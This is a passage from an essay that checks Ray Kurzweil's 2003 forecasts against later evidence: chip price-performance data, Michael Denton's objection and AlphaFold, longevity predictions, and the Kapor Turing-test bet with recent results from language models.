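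The most favourable evidence for Kurzweil is recent. Epoch AI's series grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Taken alone, those last 18 months match his rate almost exactly, but a longer comparison shows slower growth. NVIDIA's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, after allowing for inflation. Annual doubling over those nine years would have made it 512 times as cost-effective.

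Kurzweil might reasonably object that comparing GPUs with GPUs leaves out the gain from moving work onto them from ordinary processors, a kind of switch his law is supposed to include. But performance is also far below his curve. Extended to 2025, the curve gives about 50 quadrillion calculations per second for $1,000. On Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought an average of about 90 trillion 16-bit operations per second, even at the chips' theoretical best. Inflation since 2000 explains roughly a factor of two, which leaves a shortfall of about 300-fold.

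Tuomi's worry about shifting definitions applies to the newer figures too. NVIDIA's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit performance for the earlier ones. Part of the growth in their 16-bit series therefore comes from less precise arithmetic. They criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about GPU progress, for going much further and mixing results from 16-bit down to 4-bit arithmetic, which by their estimate nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. All these studies also use chips' theoretical peak speeds, which real programs often can't reach because data arrive from memory too slowly.

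### More computing or cheaper computing

The amount of computing in use has grown far faster than price-performance, mainly because people are spending more money. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a 16-fold increase in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Buyers therefore acquired about 40 times as much computing performance per quarter, a doubling about every six months. Roughly three-quarters of those doublings came from larger budgets, so treating the six-month figure as a measure of technical progress makes the law of accelerating returns look much more successful than it is.

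In Kurzweil's model, the extra spending should also make price-performance improve faster, but so far there is little sign of this beyond the Blackwell spurt. Three years may be too short to tell, because new chips take years to design. Heavy demand can also raise prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA datacenter GPUs had doubled every 1.4 years, but launch prices had doubled every five, so performance per dollar took two years to double.

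The boom is also a problem for Tuomi, who had expected demand to start holding the industry back as computing became a larger part of the economy. Customers have instead been buying chips on a scale that would have seemed implausible in 2002. Still, artificial intelligence looks much like the calculator, the PC and the web in his account. Each was a new use for chips that came largely from outside the chip industry and gave it another reason to grow.

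## From computing power to minds: the forecasts and Denton's objection

Kurzweil never equated cheap computing with intelligence. In *Essay for E-School News*, Kurzweil (2003) imagined critics complaining that future computers would "just be fast calculators", and agreed that the hard question was where the software would come from. The essay, which grew out of a March 2003 talk at a conference on technology for disabled people, gives his fullest answer from that year. He expected hardware to reach the capacity of the human brain and brain scanning to supply the design. Engineers would then build strong AI, which would soon outgrow human intelligence, and people would merge with it.

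### The route to strong AI

Kurzweil reckoned that $1,000 in 2003 bought the computing capacity of something between an insect's brain and a mouse's. He thought computers would reach the capacity of a human brain by 2020, and that $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth by 2029. His estimate of the brain's capacity came from simple multiplication. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the Discovery Institute's book about him, he gave the brain about 100 trillion connections, each taking about five milliseconds to reset. If each reset counts as one calculation, the brain can manage at most

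10¹⁴ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The number of calculations equivalent to one reset is a guess. A connection may do more work per reset than one calculation, or a well-designed program may get the same result with far fewer calculations. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil allowed for a figure as low as 10¹⁴.

He had two reasons for thinking that engineers could copy the brain's design. One was the size of the genome. He told the chat's participants that its 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes, compress to about 24 million bytes, and that half of those describe the brain. If so, the brain's starting design is quite short, and the rest comes from learning.

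His other reason was progress in scanning. In a June 2003 keynote to radiologists, which Ridley covered in *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, Kurzweil said that the resolution of non-invasive brain scans was doubling every year and that scanners able to show individual signals would be working within two or three years. He also saw the brain as several hundred specialised organs that researchers could work out one at a time. Models of the auditory system had already improved speech recognition. He called it "a conservative projection" that people would understand the brain's principles of operation within 20 or 25 years.

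According to the abstract of Kurzweil's October lecture to audio engineers, machines that matched human intelligence would "necessarily soar past it" because information technology would keep accelerating and machines could share their knowledge instantly. A computer that has mastered a task can copy what it learned to thousands of others, which a person who has learned French can't do. "Necessarily" is too strong, since the conclusion depends on the acceleration continuing, but the advantage in copying is real even without a law of accelerating returns.

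Kurzweil expected people to keep up by adding machinery to their brains. By 2029, tiny robots in the bloodstream would communicate with neurons, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add to the brain's 100 trillion connections. He pointed out that some patients with Parkinson's disease already had neural implants, and argued that no clear line separated them from people whose brains were wholly artificial. Without a clear line, it is hard to say where a person would stop being human, but that doesn't make the later steps feasible.

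This expectation helps explain why the 2003 essay contains so little alarm. Kurzweil wrote that the result would not be "just an alien invasion of intelligent machines". But in April that year he told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that engineered pathogens and self-replicating nanotechnology could do great harm. He opposed bans on whole fields, which he thought would drive the work underground, and preferred narrow restrictions and more spending on defences. KurzweilAI's report of his December seminar at MIT also mentions rogue uses and regulation. No surviving account shows whether he raised any of this in the Stanford keynote, and the August press release does not mention dangers.

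### Denton's objection and Kurzweil's reply

The genome argument has a weakness that leads to Denton's objection. The length of a set of instructions is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what they produce. A protein's gene may be only a few hundred letters long, yet by 2003 biologists had spent decades trying to predict proteins' shapes from their genes.

According to the conference's August press release, Denton held that the proteins in living things have emergent properties that would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to model with technology. An emergent property is one that a whole has but its separate parts do not. The headline called Denton a vitalist, someone who believes that life involves something beyond ordinary physical mechanism, but the text of the release raised this only as a question.

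Denton had made the case at length in *Organism and Machine*, his chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), the Discovery Institute's book. He argued that strong AI rests on a poor analogy between organisms and machines. Organisms copy themselves, assemble themselves, change form as they develop and regrow damaged parts, and no machine did these things. They are also put together differently. A gear has the same shape in a box as in a clock, but a protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and the shape of any stretch of the chain depends on the rest. Denton thought an engineer could not reproduce this kind of order by designing parts separately and then assembling them.

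Kurzweil summed up his position in the title of his reply in the same book, *Applying Organic Design Principles to Machines Is Not an Analogy But a Strategy*. He largely accepted Denton's description of organisms and existing machines, but saw no reason why machines had to stay that way. His own pattern-recognition programs already used methods borrowed from biology, including neural networks and simulated evolution, and their abilities emerged from training without anyone designing them piece by piece.

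Kurzweil was right that a list of things machines have not done is weak evidence of what they can't do, but his examples were all software. A neural network may organise itself, but it runs on a factory-made chip that cannot repair itself. He had shown that machines could use some of an organism's methods, which is far from showing that they could have all of its properties.

### Modelling proteins, building organisms and thinking

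Denton's objection contains three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false: that nobody can model protein folding, that nobody can build organisms as engineers build machines, and that machines can't think.

The claim about folding has held up worst. About ten weeks after the Stanford debate, Kuhlman and colleagues (2003), in *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy*, described a 93-amino-acid protein they had designed on a computer to have a fold unknown in nature. When they made the protein, its structure closely matched the design.

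Prediction took longer. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) described AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind. It starts with a protein's sequence and searches for related sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures combines these clues and calculates where the atoms go. In a blind test on structures not yet published, its median error for the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

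Denton could correctly reply that AlphaFold gives the finished shape without simulating how the chain folds into it, and that many proteins have flexible regions with no single shape. But he had suggested that technology might never model such properties, and AlphaFold models one of the most important of them very well. In another paper cited in the press release, he had argued that protein folds are a limited set of natural forms fixed by physical law, much like crystals. If so, protein folds have patterns that a computer can learn.

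His claim about building organisms remains open. AlphaFold isn't evidence either way, because predicting the shape of a part is very different from making a whole that grows and heals. Even when a protein is designed on a computer, living bacteria usually make it from an artificial gene. When Gibson and colleagues (2010) made a bacterium with a synthetic genome, they had to put the genome into an existing cell. Nobody has built a cell from scratch the way a factory builds an engine, let alone an embryo, though Kurzweil may still be right that nothing forbids it.

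The claim that machines cannot think needs an extra premise, that thinking depends on growth, self-repair or some other property peculiar to organisms. Language models cast serious doubt on that premise, since they reason and converse while running on hardware with none of those properties. If "thinking" means having conscious experience, though, their performance doesn't settle whether they think. In the ISCID chat, Kurzweil expected people to accept machines as conscious, but called this "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one".

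### How the 2003 forecasts turned out

Kurzweil gave dates for most of his forecasts, which makes them easier to check than Denton's objection. The table lists the main forecasts from his 2003 essay and talks.

| Forecast | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket reading machines for blind people | Within a few years | Kurzweil helped launch one in 2006 |
| A drug that lets people eat freely without gaining weight | About 2008 | Missed |
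| Full-immersion virtual reality as a routine experience | 2010 | Missed |
| A halt to ageing in mice | 2013 | Missed |
| Life expectancy rising by over a year each year | 2013 | Missed; he now expects something similar around 2032 |
| Hardware with the capacity of the brain | 2020 | Met by supercomputers, missed at $1,000 |
| An end to most of the handicap from spinal injuries | 2020 | Missed; experimental implants exist |
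| A halt to ageing in people | Perhaps 2023 | Missed |
| An understanding of the brain's principles | 2023 to 2028 | Far from complete |
| Machines at human level | 2029 | Not yet due |

The fastest supercomputers passed 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second well before 2020, but Kurzweil's forecast was about what $1,000 would buy. At the late-2025 prices in Epoch AI's data, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about $220,000. If the brain needs only 10¹⁴, $1,000 bought almost enough. The forecast is a weak test of his law, because whether it was almost right or wrong by a factor of 200 depends on how much computing the brain needs, which has not been measured.

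Kurzweil's forecasts for 2010 started an argument over how to judge their accuracy. He had said that computers would "disappear" into clothing and eyeglasses and write images directly on the retina. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the journalist John Rennie objected that this was false if taken literally and, if taken loosely, had already come true when Kurzweil repeated it in 2005, because smartphones were on sale. Kurzweil counted 102 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book as entirely or essentially correct. He defended one about displays in eyeglasses by saying that he had never said they would be common.

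That defence doesn't work for the 2003 essay, in which Kurzweil described a device that projected his three-dimensional image to an audience in Vienna and wrote that by 2010 "we all will be able to do this routinely". His website republished the essay on 2 October, less than three weeks after a similar device had failed at Stanford.

His medical forecasts were the least accurate. At a conference that year, James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said that a drug allowing people to eat without gaining weight was 50 years away. Kurzweil said it was close to five, because researchers had already produced the effect in mice by altering a gene. The weight-loss drugs that spread in the 2020s work mainly by reducing appetite, so they don't quite match what either man described, but Kurzweil's date was clearly too early. Results in mice often don't carry over to people, and even when they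 do, clinical trials take years.

Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing have also been too early. In 2003 he said that life expectancy was growing by about 120 days a year and would be growing by more than a year annually within ten years. In the United States it rose by less than two years between 2003 and 2024. He now forecasts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life for every year that passes. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that he expected this around 2030 in his 2024 book and has said 2032 in interviews this year. His forecast date has therefore moved from 2013 to 2032 in the 23 years since the keynote.

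The claim has also become narrower. In 2003 Kurzweil spoke of human life expectancy in general, but the 2024 book refers to "the most diligent and informed people", a group that is much harder to measure. Other optimists are more cautious. Hopewell reports that the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey gives even odds for the mid-to-late 2030s, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. The gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky considers dramatic life extension implausible this century. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) points out that most of the relevant treatments are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research. Kurzweil answers that AI will shorten the research by simulating biology, but people will still have to wait to find out whether a treatment lets them live longer.

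### The Turing test and the Kapor bet

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up much better, and he has not moved it. In 2002 he bet the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and machines and try to tell which are which. Kapor doubted that a machine without a body, emotions or human experience could pass as human. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

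Kurzweil said in the ISCID chat that machines were "not yet close" to passing the Turing test. By 2025 some were passing a short version. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports on 1,023 games played by 284 participants, in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and kept replies very short, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, which suggests that most judges were not just guessing.

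The bet is considerably harder to win. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, under which three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. Two hours allow far more awkward questions than the eight messages of a typical game in Jones and Bergen's study. Their judges mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The judges who did best said something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions, and a committee could choose judges who knew to do that.

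Nobody appears to have won the bet yet. When people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil found it lacking and did not claim victory (Press and Appearances, *How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 85% chance of winning (Barnett, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

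If he does win, it will not be by the route he described. Jones and Bergen describe language models as systems that learn to produce language from its statistical patterns and from feedback. Developers trained these models on enormous quantities of human writing, without scanning anyone's brain. Brain mapping has moved much more slowly. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) mapped about 140,000 neurons using slices of a dead fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

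Even so, Kurzweil showed good judgement in the 2002 chat. He said that hand-written rules would never produce anything as supple as human intelligence, and he favoured large networks that learn to recognise patterns, when many researchers thought otherwise. But he expected the key insights to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he based the 2029 date partly on how fast scanners were improving. A machine that passes by then would confirm the date but not that part of his reasoning.

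He still forecasts the same sequence. He again said that computers would reach human level by 2029 and "then quickly soar past us" in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*, the announcement of a talk he gave in October 2025. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he expects people to have fully merged with AI by 2045, with a millionfold increase in intelligence. He called the threats from AI "real", a plainer warning than any in the 2003 essay.
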